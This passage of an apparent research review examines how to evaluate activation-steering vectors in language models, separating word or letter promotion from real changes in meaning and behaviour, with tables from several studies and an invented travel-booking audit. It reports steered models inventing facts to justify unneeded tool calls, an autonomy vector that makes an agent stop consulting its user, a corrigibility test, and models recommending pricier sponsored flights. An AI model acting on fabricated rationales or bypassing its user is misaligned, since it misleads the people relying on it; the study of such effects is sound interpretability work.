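Yuan and Vlachos compared the vector with a word-only baseline that added 3.0 directly to the target label's logit. This logit bias also reached 100% when applied only to the failing rules. On three other reasoning tasks, its accuracy matched steering's exactly in both Llama and Qwen-3.5-9B. The match means little for Llama, because both interventions made it answer "contradiction" to everything, which guarantees the same accuracy. The match is more informative for Qwen, which still gave some answers of each kind.

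The token-position test is stronger evidence. The models write their reasoning before the label. Adding the vector only at the label gave the full 100% recovery, while adding it only during the reasoning gave none. The label could therefore change without any change in the reasoning before it. The vector came from states at the label, so the test doesn't show that reasoning is impossible to steer.

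In another control, the experimenters fitted a linear map from Llama's internal states to Qwen's and used it to transfer the vector. Accuracy in Qwen rose from 6.2% to 96.6%, while a random map left it at 6.2%. The experimenters suggest that the two models represent the output labels in similar ways, but the result could also mean that they share a representation of contradiction itself. This test does not distinguish between the two explanations.

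A vector built from randomly shuffled successes and failures also turned "entailment" into "contradiction". Shuffling should cancel most of the difference between the labels, but the experimenters rescaled the vector to a fixed length, which would magnify any remaining imbalance. Chance would then decide which label the vector favoured, so one shuffled vector is weak evidence. A more direct check would be to compute the cosine between the original vector and the difference between the labels' unembedding rows, but the experimenters left this to future work.

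The main result comes from a single model with about a billion parameters. The protocol requires at least 95% accuracy before steering, but Qwen got only 45.2% of the entailment items right. Qwen's own vector raised this to 74.2% by making it answer "entailment" more often. This is consistent with a push toward a label, but Qwen failed more than half of the items before steering, so it had little competence that steering could reduce.

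The choice of strength is a more serious problem. The paper states that no strength restored accuracy on the contradictions without damaging it on the entailments. Yet its table of strengths shows 100% accuracy at 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and accuracy collapses only at 1.5, the strength used in the main test. The table's unsteered accuracy of 69.6% matches the full mixture of items, not the contradictions alone. If the table is right, a weaker vector corrected the contradictions without harming the entailments.

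Even that would not show that the model's reasoning had improved, because adding a fixed amount to one word's logit can pass the test if the model already ranks the items correctly and only its threshold is wrong. Suppose the logit of "contradiction" minus that of "entailment" is −2 on contradiction items and −6 on entailment items, so the model always answers "entailment". Adding 3 to the "contradiction" logit changes the differences to +1 and −3, and every answer is correct. Adding 8 changes them to +6 and +2, and every answer is "contradiction". The protocol would count the result at 3 as a repair of the model's reasoning. Running the logit bias at each strength as well would show whether the vector did more than move the threshold.

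### Reassigning the answer letters

Changing what each answer letter stands for separates word from meaning without a second set of rules. The earlier example from Gao and colleagues was one of five reassignments they tested. The models judged whether a behaviour was taboo, normal or expected in a given situation, and each of the three contrasts between these labels had its own vector.

The letter effect in the table is the change in the log-likelihood margin between the two letters that stood for the contrasted labels during extraction. The meaning effect is the same change for the letters that stand for those labels during the test. Both are averages over four models, after subtracting the effects of random vectors of the same length.

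| What A, B and C stand for | Letter effect | Meaning effect | Meaning effect if only the old letters moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 | −1.5 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 | −1.5 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 | 0 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 | 0 |

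The last column gives calculated values for vectors that act only on letters. Suppose the vector from taboo to expected raises C by 1.5, lowers A by 1.5 and leaves B unchanged. In the second row, A now means expected and B means taboo, so the meaning effect is −1.5 − 0 = −1.5. The values shown are averages over the three contrasts, assuming that they have equal effects.

Most of the measured meaning effects are higher than this calculation predicts, so steering probably also depended on the meaning to some extent. Movement in the third letter could explain part of the gap, though. The letter effect was larger than the meaning effect under every reassignment.

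Without steering, the models classified 47% to 51% of the items correctly, compared with 33% by chance, so they could use the new letters at least some of the time. The letter effect was still larger than the meaning effect when Gao and colleagues kept only the pairs that a model had solved under all six assignments.

The letter C also usually marks the last row, so a vector could favour a position in the list. To separate the effect of the symbol from that of its position, they reordered the rows and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. They treated C, Z and 3 as equivalent when measuring the symbol effect in this test.

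| Model | Meaning effect | Symbol effect | Row effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

Three models mainly followed the symbol, while Qwen mainly followed the meaning. The symbol effect was much weaker with symbols not used in extraction, so much of the original effect depended on the particular extraction letters. In Mistral, it fell from 4.68 with A, B and C to 0.97 with X, Y and Z, and to 0.32 with numbers.

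### Layers, positions and tasks

The result also depends on where the experimenter adds the vector. Gao and colleagues scaled the vectors to equal length and measured changes in the probabilities of the options. At 50% of the model's depth, the meaning effect was larger than the letter effect by 0.061. At the later depths, the letter effect was larger, by 0.098 at 62.5%, 0.236 at 75% and 0.208 at 87.5%.

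Next, they extracted vectors from the end of the scenario, before the model had read the options. This reduced the letter effect from 0.218 to 0.004, but the meaning effect stayed close to zero, so the new vectors were no better evidence of control over a concept.

They also split each original vector into two parts. The part along directions that strongly affect the letters' logits contained only 15.4% of the vector's squared length but kept 96.3% of the letter effect. The other part kept 1.0% of the letter effect, and its meaning effect was also small, so removing the letter content did not reveal a strong effect of meaning.

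On MNLI, the letter effect was again larger than the meaning effect in Gemma, Llama and Mistral, while the meaning effect was larger in Qwen. Poor performance does not explain this difference. Gemma classified 64% to 67% of the items correctly without steering, compared with 61% to 83% for Qwen, yet Gemma's vectors followed the letters most strongly.

On Social Chemistry 101, a dataset that labels actions as bad, ok or good, the average meaning effect was positive and larger than the letter effect under all five reassignments. This may be due to the task or to the choice of layers. For three of the four models, the experimenters used earlier layers than in the other tests, and earlier layers had favoured meaning in the first dataset. Testing both datasets at the same layers would separate these explanations.

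Averaging vectors extracted under all six letter assignments reduced the dependence on letters in every model. Llama and Gemma then followed the meaning more than the letter, while Mistral still slightly favoured the letter. Under the original letters, the gain fell from 4.62 to 1.26, but it rose from 2.85 to 3.91 when the model had to complete the answer with a label such as *taboo* instead of a letter. The letter test used the same six assignments as the extraction, so it does not show how the averaged vector handles a new assignment.

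### When written answers disagree with multiple choice

A vector that passes a letter test may not have the same effect in ordinary text. Gao and colleagues tested three vectors published by Panickssery and colleagues on two Llama 2 models. They measured the multiple-choice margin and had three judges rate, from 0 to 10, written answers for the same behaviours.

| Steering toward | Change in multiple-choice margin | Change in rating of written answers |
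| --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucination | 3.3 | 1.60 |
| Refusal | 3.3 | −0.13 |
| Sycophancy | −0.5 | 1.11 |

The columns have different scales, so only the direction of each change is comparable. Adding the refusal vector strongly shifted the models toward the refusing option in the multiple-choice test but did not make them refuse more often in their own words. Swapping the letters A and B barely changed the multiple-choice effect, so a bias toward one letter cannot explain the discrepancy. The vector may help the models pick out a description of refusal without making them refuse. The steering was probably not too weak to affect the written answers, since those tests used larger multipliers.

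With the sycophancy vector, by contrast, written answers became more sycophantic, but multiple choice alone would have suggested that the vector failed. The models also differed in ways the averages don't show. The hallucination rating rose by 2.72 in the larger model but by only 0.29 in the smaller one, where the change could have been chance.

### From one format or language to another

Vectors can also carry the format or language of the texts used to build them. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared two kinds of vector for relations such as antonyms, synonyms and causes. Both are sums of outputs from a few attention heads. A function vector uses the heads that most improve the model's answers when it has to infer a task from examples. A concept vector uses heads whose outputs are similar for the same relation across formats and languages.

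Both function vectors and concept vectors were built from English examples, French examples and English multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. Function vectors from the same format were nearly identical, with an average cosine of 0.90. Concept vectors from the same format had an average cosine of 0.55, so they contained less of the format, but still some.

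The steering test used prompts that mixed examples of one relation with English-to-French translations. The last word of one prompt was *salty*. The unsteered model assigned a probability of 49% to the beginning of the French translation and 2% to the antonym, *sweet*. The table shows which token's probability increased most with antonym vectors, in percentage points.

| Vector built from | Function vector | Concept vector |
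| --- | --- | --- |
| English examples | *sweet*, +56 | *sweet*, +49 |
| French examples | *su*, +31 | *sweet*, +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket, +53 | *sweet*, +35 |

The token *su* is probably the beginning of *sucré*, French for *sweet*. If so, the function vector from French examples kept the relation between opposites but gave the answer in the wrong language. A score that counted only *sweet* would record this as a complete failure. The function vector from multiple-choice questions mainly produced a piece of formatting, which doesn't show whether it captured the relation.

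In a second test, the prompts mixed Spanish antonyms with Spanish-to-English translations. Concept vectors built from English examples now favoured Spanish antonyms, such as *muerto* (dead) for *vivo* (alive), which would not happen if the vectors always made English words more likely.

The concept vectors had smaller effects overall than function vectors did in their own format, and almost no effect on prompts without examples. They seem to strengthen a relation that the prompt already contains. But translation was the only competing task, so the vectors might just weaken translation instead. Mixing antonyms with synonyms would test this. If the antonym vector strengthens the antonym relation, it should favour *sweet* over *briny* after *salty*, though neither is a translation.

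### When the right output depends on the next step

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) give an example of stronger evidence in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They fine-tuned a model to read a list of moves and write the state after each one. The state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They then edited the model's internal state to encode the opposite bit, but left the written text unchanged.

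If the model uses the edited bit, its next answer should depend on both the edit and the next move. Under two sets of rules, the model gave the answer that followed from the edited bit in 80% and 91% of cases. Random edits of the same kind produced that answer in about 2% of cases. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the next move, the answer usually changed to match. An edit that only made one output token more likely would have favoured the same answer after either move.

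An experimenter could adapt this idea to caution. A vector for caution should lower the recommended investment in a risky restaurant but raise the recommended size of an emergency fund. A vector that only promotes small numbers would lower both.

Shih and colleagues also tested function vectors on ordinary language tasks. When they changed the output labels but kept the task the same, the unsteered models followed the new labels. But the effect of steering did not reverse to match, and part of it stayed tied to the old label. So the vectors were not acting as a general signal for the correct answer.

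### Strengthening what the model already prefers

A vector can track something other than the concept or a particular word. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that vectors for properties such as correctness often track the probability that the model already gives to each answer. Steering along such a vector should strengthen the answer that was already more probable.

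The test used a Gemma model with four billion parameters and questions about social bias and safety. A fixed vector built to favour correct answers favoured whichever answer the model was already more likely to give, even when that answer was wrong.

A vector that strengthens whichever answer the model already prefers can look like a successful correctness vector on an easy test. Suppose the model prefers the right answer on 80% of questions. If steering raises the right answer's log-odds by 1 on those questions and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average gain is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Reporting the two groups separately shows that steering makes the right answer less likely on the questions where the model already preferred a wrong one.

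The same idea complicates the contradiction study. Yu and colleagues found that vectors built from questions where the model preferred the wrong answer pointed in nearly the opposite direction. Such a vector would push against the model's preferences. Llama preferred "entailment" on almost every item, so pushing against its preferences would produce nearly the same errors as pushing toward the word "contradiction". Telling the two apart would require items on which the model already prefers "contradiction", and Llama gave that answer to only two of the 500.

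### What each outcome supports

| Outcome with the vector fixed | What it supports | What could still explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The output follows the meaning under new words, letters and formats | The effect does not depend on the words used in extraction | The vector promotes synonyms or translations, or moves a threshold |
| The output follows the old word or letter | Lexical injection | A different layer might follow the meaning |
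| Both effects are positive | A mixture, whose parts the experimenter can report separately | The balance may differ between models |
| The relation survives but the old language or format comes with it | The vector contains the concept together with its format | A broader push toward that language or format |
| The output follows the model's earlier preference | A change in confidence | The test items may be too easy or too hard |
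| The output hardly changes | No evidence of transfer | The setting may be wrong, or the model may not understand the new task |

The experimenter should write down the predictions for the first two rows before running the test. Otherwise, they could easily call a French antonym a success for one vector and a failure for another.

### The wrong layer or strength

A vector that fails a transfer test might have worked at another layer or strength. This explanation is reasonable when the output hardly changes. It is less convincing when steering strongly favours the old letter, because the vector was then clearly strong enough to affect the answer. But a different layer might still change what the vector controls, as the results of Gao and colleagues show.

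Trying every setting on the final test and reporting the best one can make a vector appear to change meaning when it doesn't. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, the best of 25 independent settings for such a vector would show an effect of about 0.2 on average by chance.

The experimenter should therefore choose the layer and strength using items outside the final test. These items should also include some with reassigned words or letters. In the data from Gao and colleagues, the gain under the original letters was 0.238 at half depth and 0.305 at 75% depth. An experimenter who used this gain to choose among the four depths tested would have picked 75%, where the letter effect exceeded the meaning effect by the widest margin.

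Three answer letters can be assigned in six ways. An experimenter could use the original assignment for extraction, two others for selection and the remaining three for the final test. The experimenter should select a setting by its meaning effect, with a limit on damage to items the model already answers correctly. After choosing a setting, the experimenter runs the final test once and reports whether the unsteered model uses each new assignment correctly.

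The studies in this section meet this standard to different degrees. Gao and colleagues fixed the main layers and strength in advance, which prevents selective reporting but does not find the setting that transfers best. Opiełka and colleagues chose one strength and number of heads for each model based on the average effect on antonyms across all three formats, so tuning on English alone does not explain why their function vectors failed. However, the example with *salty* comes from the relation used for tuning, so the other relations provide a more independent test. For one of the four models, the best strength was the highest tried, so a higher value might have worked better.

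The contradiction study meets the standard least well. Its table suggests that selecting on a mix of both kinds of rule would have led to a weaker vector, and the fall to 40.4% might then have been much smaller.

If transfer still fails after careful selection, the failure is evidence against that vector at the layers and strengths tested, but the model may still have the concept. In the antonym experiment, function vectors failed to transfer in the same models where concept vectors succeeded, and the two kinds of vector shared none of their five highest-ranked heads in any of the four models.

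## Scoring decisions and actions instead of statements

A behavioural outcome is what the model does, such as which option it chooses, which tool it calls or how much money it transfers. If a caution vector makes the model write *careful* ten more times but the model still invests $20,000, the recorded outcome is $20,000. Extra concept words don't raise the score by themselves, and measuring the amount invested doesn't require a word list or a judge.

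Inserted words can still change the outcome by influencing the text that follows them, so the word-only baseline is useful here too. Suppose the average investment is $14,000 without steering, $6,000 with steering, and $13,000 with a word bias that inserts the words as often as steering does. The bias then reproduces only $1,000 of the $8,000 drop.

### Designing the outcome

The program that runs the experiment should record the decision, not the model's description of it. For the restaurant question, the experimenter can give the model a simulated bank account and a transfer function, then log the amount transferred. A model may write that it will move $2,000 but then call the function with 20,000. The experimenter can also have the model decide before explaining in half of the runs. Comparing the two halves shows whether the effect depends on the text the model writes before deciding.

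The correct decision should vary across items, because otherwise a general increase in one action can look like better judgement. In an invented example, a model can search the web, and 50 of 100 requests need a search.

| Condition | Searches when needed | Searches when not needed | Correct decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 70 |
| Vector that promotes searching | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 55 |
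| Vector that improves judgement | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 90 |

Both vectors raise accuracy from 60% to 90% on the requests that need a search. But one of them makes the model search almost regardless of need, which is visible only on the requests that don't need a search.

*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reports that adding a vector strongly reduced tool calls in all five models, but the value of those calls depended on the task. In mathematics, many of the lost calls seem to have been redundant. Losing calls did more damage on questions about time and a user's intentions, which the models could not answer from memory.

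*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) adds the steering vector where the model wrongly skipped a tool and subtracts it where the model called one unnecessarily, so every change of action counts as a correction. The results are good evidence for the paper's claim that the vector influences tool calls. They don't show that the vector helps the model recognise when it needs a tool, because the experimenters already used that information to decide whether to add or subtract the vector.

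### An early set of criteria

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, argued that a steering evaluation should meet four criteria:

- It tests the model on open-ended text, in a context similar to the intended use.
- It takes the model's token probabilities into account as well as the text it happens to produce.
- It allows comparisons between different behaviours.
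- It compares the results with an informative baseline, such as the unsteered model.

They supported the first criterion with the corrigibility vector that Panickssery and colleagues had published. They told Llama 2 7B Chat never to let a user change it, then asked it to authorise a change to a more formal tone. The steered model chose "Yes" when the question listed two options, but when it listed none, the model replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. One sampled answer per format is weak evidence alone, but Gao and colleagues later found a similar gap for refusal.

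For the second criterion, they steered the model toward short-sighted choices and asked whether it wanted a car now or a better one in a year. The model wrote that it preferred the "latter option", but *latter* and *immediate* each had a probability of 0.39 at that point, so another random seed could have produced the opposite answer. Without steering, *immediate* was not among the ten most probable tokens, so steering raised its probability even though the sampled answer looks like a failure.

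Pres and colleagues also objected to counting wedding words, because the method does not work for abstract behaviours that lack a clear vocabulary. Their alternative uses two prewritten continuations for each prompt, one that matches the behaviour and one that opposes it. Steering should make the first more likely and the second less likely. They score steering by the average change in a rescaled log-likelihood over the quarter of continuations where the unsteered model's preference for the behaviour was weakest.

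| Steering toward | Matching continuations | Opposing continuations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Truthfulness | +0.08 | −0.08 |
| Corrigibility | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Short-sightedness | −0.02 | −0.05 |

The truthfulness result comes from a different method, which steers selected attention heads. The other two vectors made both kinds of continuation less likely. Reporting only the difference between the two kinds of continuation would have hidden this.

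This metric can still reward lexical injection, since promoting *immediate* raises the likelihood of any continuation that contains the word. The continuations may also be unlike anything Llama would write, as Pres and colleagues acknowledge, because GPT-4 wrote them. None of their criteria requires the model to act.

Later studies meet some of the same criteria, though not necessarily because of this proposal. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) scores 50 behaviours by how strongly the text expresses each trait, and finds no meaningful relationship between this score and the distance between the positive and negative activations. *Where Steering Signals Come From* applies one definition of success to four kinds of target, from everyday objects to refusal. Both studies still score text. The risk-taking study from the first section goes further by using behavioural tasks as well as token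 probabilities and a random-vector baseline.

### Self-reports and risky choices

In that study, *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1, OLMo-3 and Ministral-3. They measured behaviour with two games. In the Columbia Card Task, the model is told that some of 32 cards carry a large loss, and it gives in advance the number it will turn over. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, it gives the number of times it will pump up a balloon that earns money with each pump but bursts at an unknown point.

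For self-reports, they used the BFI-44, a general personality questionnaire that never mentions risk, and DOSPERT, a questionnaire about 30 risky activities. They kept the games and the questionnaires in separate prompts so that answers to one could not influence answers to the other.

They measured the results of adding and of subtracting each vector, then divided the difference by the standard deviation of the same difference for random vectors. An effect counted only if it exceeded 3.5 of these standard deviations in the intended direction. The table gives the medians.

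| Source of the vector | Behaviour | Self-report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions for the game, such as "Take maximum risks" | 6.2 | 6.9 (BFI-44), 33.4 (DOSPERT) |
| The model's own choices in the game | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles that don't mention risk | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors from descriptions and personality profiles passed the threshold in 31 of 40 self-report tests and in none of the 40 behavioural tests. These vectors still had no reliable effect on behaviour at eight times the strength, so weak steering does not explain the result. Putting the same descriptions in the prompt instead also affected self-reports much more than behaviour.

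The instruction vectors seem to change both, but much of their behavioural effect came from cues about quantity. One set of instructions includes "Flip as many cards as possible", and a larger number means more risk in both games. Kocielnik and colleagues built a comparison vector from "Always turn over many cards" and "Always turn over few cards", which don't mention risk. It changed the model's play in the card game about one and a half times as much as the vector from the risk instructions.

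They then removed twelve such directions, for task wording, quantities and answer formats, from the instruction vectors. On average, the vectors kept 32% of their behavioural effect, and what remained did not pass the threshold at any strength. Removing just 5% of one vector's length reduced its effect by 59%.

Surface differences, such as larger numbers in the answers, can therefore affect scores on a behavioural task too. The experimenter could reduce this problem by also asking how many cards to leave face down. A vector that promotes large numbers would raise both answers, while one that promotes risk-taking would raise the number turned over and lower the number left face down.

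The vectors from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect after the removal, but only 7% of the effect carried over from one game to the other. This counts against both a general push toward larger numbers and a general willingness to take risks, since either would have worked in both games. The results support the narrower claim that the vectors make the model turn over more cards in one particular game.

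Kocielnik and colleagues also mixed two vectors to move self-reports and behaviour in opposite directions. Reversing the self-report vector in the mixture raised the share of cases where this happened from 8.5% to 77%. A steered model's self-reports can therefore sound cautious while its choices become riskier.

The games are limited tests of behaviour. The models state one choice in an imaginary game, and the choice has no consequences for them. In the balloon game, plain numbers received only about 4% of the models' probability, so the score leaves out most of what the models would have written. The card game doesn't have this problem, since valid answers received 98% of the probability.

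### Word overlap between extraction texts and test items

A vector may change a questionnaire score because its extraction texts resemble the questions. Kocielnik and colleagues compared every extraction text with every question. They divided the number of content words the two shared by the number of distinct content words in the two combined. For example, one extraction text describes a person who "happily bets a large sum on a single hand of cards", or on "a long-shot gamble". A DOSPERT item reads "Betting a day's income at the horse races". If *bets* and *betting* count as the same word, the two share 1 of 13 content words, an overlap of about 0.08.

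They reported the highest overlap as well as the average, which matters because an average over hundreds of pairs can hide one near-copy. They also built vectors from the questionnaire items to show how high the overlap could get.

| Extraction texts | Questionnaire | Highest word overlap | Highest overlap for texts built from the items |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Descriptions of risky activities | DOSPERT | 0.300 | 0.667 |
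| Personality profiles | BFI-44 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The personality profiles overlap with the BFI-44 as much as texts built from its own items do, and Kocielnik and colleagues concede that the objection is serious for these profiles. For the risky activities, the vector's cosine similarity with the one built from DOSPERT items was at most 0.036, so the shared words did not make the two vectors similar.

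Counting content words misses similarities in sentence form. For example, several extraction texts begin "Act as if you're someone who", and the BFI-44 items begin "I see myself as someone who". An experimenter should therefore also rewrite the test items in a different form and check whether the effect remains.

### A real change in the wrong behaviour

Steering can change actions substantially without changing the intended trait. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) built vectors for five traits of AI agents: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference. The model, Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, worked through 50 scenarios in each condition and could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help.

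The model's tool calls showed a change in behavior that a count of words such as *independent* could not have established. Without steering, 78% of the calls were questions to the user, and the model never ran code. With the autonomy vector at a strength of 2, questions fell to 5% of calls, while running code rose to 48% and web searches rose from 22% to 44%. The average number of calls other than questions rose from 0.30 to 2.10 per scenario.

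But the other vectors also made the model ask less. The next table gives effects as Cohen's d, the difference between the steered and unsteered averages divided by their standard deviation.

| Vector | Score for its own trait | Autonomy score | Number of other tool calls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Tool use | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Persistence | −0.52 | 1.29 | 0.25 |
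| Risk calibration | 0.40 | 1.29 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.52 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

The risk-calibration vector would have looked like a modest success if scored only by its own measure, the share of calls that run code or write files, but its effect on the autonomy score was three times as large. The vectors for persistence and deference lowered the scores for their own traits. Yap concludes that all five vectors mainly change one tendency, to act independently or defer to the user. The vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so different internal changes seem to produce a similar change in behaviour.

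The scoring may exaggerate this pattern. A run counts as autonomous if the model never asks the user, even if it does nothing. At a strength of 5, the autonomy vector stopped all tool calls, which would earn a perfect autonomy score. The vectors for persistence and risk calibration had the highest autonomy scores but barely increased other tool calls, so they may mostly have stopped the model from asking. Yap also notes that the autonomy and deference scores are opposites by construction, since both depend on whether the model asks. The increase in other tool calls is better evidence of a shared tendency.

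A behavioural study should measure several actions for each steering vector, including some that the vector should not change, and count inaction separately.

### When the reasoning follows the action

A model's stated reasons are not independent evidence for why its action changed. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) recorded two models' internal states just before they began to reason. They computed a vector by subtracting the average state in cases where the model later called no tool from the average in cases where it called one. They then subtracted this vector on 100 new examples where the unsteered model called a tool, and added it on 100 where it did not.

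At the highest strengths, these shares of examples changed:

| Model and benchmark | From a call to no call | From no call to a call |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

In one example, a user asked Qwen to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. The unsteered model replied that it could not play the song. The steered model noted this too, but then reasoned that the tool must be meant for this request and set the volume to 100.

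Two language models classified how the reasoning had changed. They agreed on 58 of the When2Call examples in which steering made Qwen call a tool. They classified 53 of these as cases where Qwen's reasoning invented facts, settings or user intentions to support the call, and the other five as cases where it mentioned an obstacle and dismissed it. When steering removed a call on When2Call, the most common change in Qwen's reasoning was longer hesitation.

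The judges knew which answer was steered and in which direction, which may have made them more likely to see invented reasons. The volume-setting example is still clear without their judgments. A judge who read only the steered reasoning would find an argument that fits the action and might conclude that steering had changed how the model understood the request.

Esakkiraja and colleagues measured whether steering changed the action, but not whether the new action was better. They count the call to set the volume as a successful change, although the unsteered model's action was correct. When2Call includes the correct action for each request, so they could also have reported how many mistakes steering corrected and how many it caused.

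### An answer token is also a word

A steering vector can directly make an answer letter, a number or the name of a tool more likely. Reassigning the answer letters helps with this problem in multiple-choice tests, but a tool's name is harder to separate from its function.

*When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) describes earlier work in which adding the difference between two tools' activations made a model switch tools and write arguments in the new tool's format. The matching arguments could result from promoting the tool's name alone, because an unsteered model normally fills in arguments that match the tool name it has just written. A better comparison would add a bias to the first token of the tool's name and leave the internal state alone. If this bias produces the same calls, the matching arguments are no evidence that the steering vector did more than promote the name.

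The timing of steering can also help rule out direct promotion. When Yap added the autonomy vector, its effect on other tool calls was 1.01 if the vector was present throughout, 0.61 if it was present only while the model processed the prompt, and 0.02 if it was present only during generation. Directly raising the logits should have worked during generation, so most of the effect probably came from what the model computed while processing the prompt.

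### Disruption can look like a decision

Actions may also change because steering disrupts the model generally. With the altruism vector, the highest average gift in the Dictator Game was $55, more than half of the sum available. If the sum was $100, a model that picked amounts at random would give $50 on average. *Persona Vectors in Games* also reports that strong steering away from altruism raised the offers. This would not happen if the vector simply moved the model along a scale from selfish to generous, but general disruption could explain it.

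The usual control is a random vector, but Esakkiraja and colleagues used a vector for true versus false statements with a similar activation norm. It changed none of the tool decisions. Yap reports no such control. The unsteered model mostly asked the user, so almost any disruption could have made it ask less often. Disruption is a less plausible explanation for the effects of the autonomy vector, which increased other calls sevenfold and reduced the share of scenarios without any tool call from 38% to 30%.

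The choice of items can make disruption easier to recognise. If the unsteered model gives $50 of $100, random choices leave the average at $50, while greater generosity raises it. Offering more options also helps. With two tools, a model that abandons one and still makes a call must choose the other. With ten, a model that abandons its first choice and picks again at random reaches the intended tool only one time in nine. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* distinguishes leaving a wrong choice from reaching the right one. Experimenters should report both rates and the share of outputs that contain no valid action.

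### Concepts without a natural action

Some steering targets have no obvious behaviour to score. *Where Steering Signals Come From* includes 11 everyday concepts, such as *cat*, *coffee* and *music*, and counts an answer as successful if it mentions the concept and remains readable. Mention is the right outcome to measure for these concepts because the steering was never meant to change the model's preferences, such as whether it prefers a café to a tea room.

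Refusing involves writing, but a model can write "I can't help with that" and then give the requested information anyway. The refusal score should therefore depend on whether the answer contains that information.

Several different actions can fit a concept such as justice. For example, an experimenter could ask the model to divide a bonus between two workers, one of whom did most of the work. An equal split and a split by contribution can both count as just, so the experimenter has to choose one before the test. A positive result then supports a claim about how the model divides bonuses, which is narrower than a claim about justice.

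## One steering claim audited from start to finish

In this invented experiment, a travel assistant reads a list of trips and books one. Users ask for the cheapest trip, but the assistant often books a pricier one listed first. A researcher builds a steering vector and claims it makes the assistant act on the user's stated goal. As evidence, the researcher reports that steering raises the share of answers containing words such as *cheapest* from 12% to 71%, and the average concept score from 0.4 to 1.5.

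Real assistants make this kind of mistake. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier study in which most of 23 frontier models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after a gentle nudge. List order can matter too, though its effect varies greatly between models. In the shopping experiments of *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), the first place in the list was worth a price difference of at most 3.2% to price-sensitive models, but more than 80% to Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B, which largely ignored price. The invented assistant resembles these last two models. Steering could barely improve a model that already booked the cheapest trip nearly every time.

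### The task, the pairs and the vector

The test has 200 requests, each with four trips. The first trip is never the cheapest, and the cheapest comes second, third or fourth about equally often. If the cheapest trip always came second, a vector that favoured the second trip would look like a success.

A program logs which trip the assistant books, because the assistant can name the right trip without booking it. In a real example from *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a traveller wanted the cheapest flight and hotel that met certain preferences. The assistant named one of each but recorded neither, so it earned no reward. The paper argues that leaving the choice open served the traveller, so experimenters should decide in advance how to count such answers. Here, an answer without a booking counts as not choosing the cheapest trip.

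The researcher wrote 300 contrast pairs, all about saving money. In one text of each pair, the assistant books the cheapest trip, and in the other it books the first one listed. At least one goal word (*cheap*, *cheaper*, *cheapest*, *budget*, *affordable* or *saving*) appears in 64% of the texts on the first side and 9% on the other. By the earlier formula, the vector is

v = 2c + 2(0.64 − 0.09)t = 2c + 1.1t

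where t is the contribution of the goal words, treated as one token. If c and t are equally long and at right angles, the cosine between v and c is 2/√(2² + 1.1²) ≈ 0.88. The tokens that v promotes most include *cheapest* and *budget*. None of this disproves the claim, but it gives the auditor good reason to run a word-only baseline.

The auditor also rewrites the pairs so that goal words appear equally often on both sides. This is easy here because an assistant can acknowledge a goal and then ignore it. For example, it might say, "You want the cheapest trip, so I've booked the $420 package," when another package costs $290.

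### The results

Every condition uses the same 200 requests. The auditor chose the layer and strength using 50 other requests, based on how often the model booked the cheapest option. Answers in the word-only baseline contain an average of 1.9 goal words, the same as the steered answers. The random condition uses ten random vectors of the same length as the steering vector, each applied to 20 of the requests.

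The judge rates from 0 to 2 to what extent the goal of a cheap trip is present in each answer. It receives the answers unlabelled and shuffled, as in Tan and colleagues' *SAEScientist-Bench*.

| Condition | Answers with goal words | Concept score | Cheapest trip booked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered | 12% | 0.4 | 31% |
| Steered | 71% | 1.5 | 34% |
| Word-only baseline | 70% | 1.4 | 32% |
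| Random vector | 13% | 0.4 | 30% |
| Steered, goal words blocked | 0% | 0.5 | 33% |
| Vector from crossed pairs | 24% | 0.6 | 33% |

### What 200 answers can show

Steering raised correct bookings from 62 to 68 out of 200, a gain of 3 percentage points. For two independent samples of size n, the 95% interval for the difference between two shares is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

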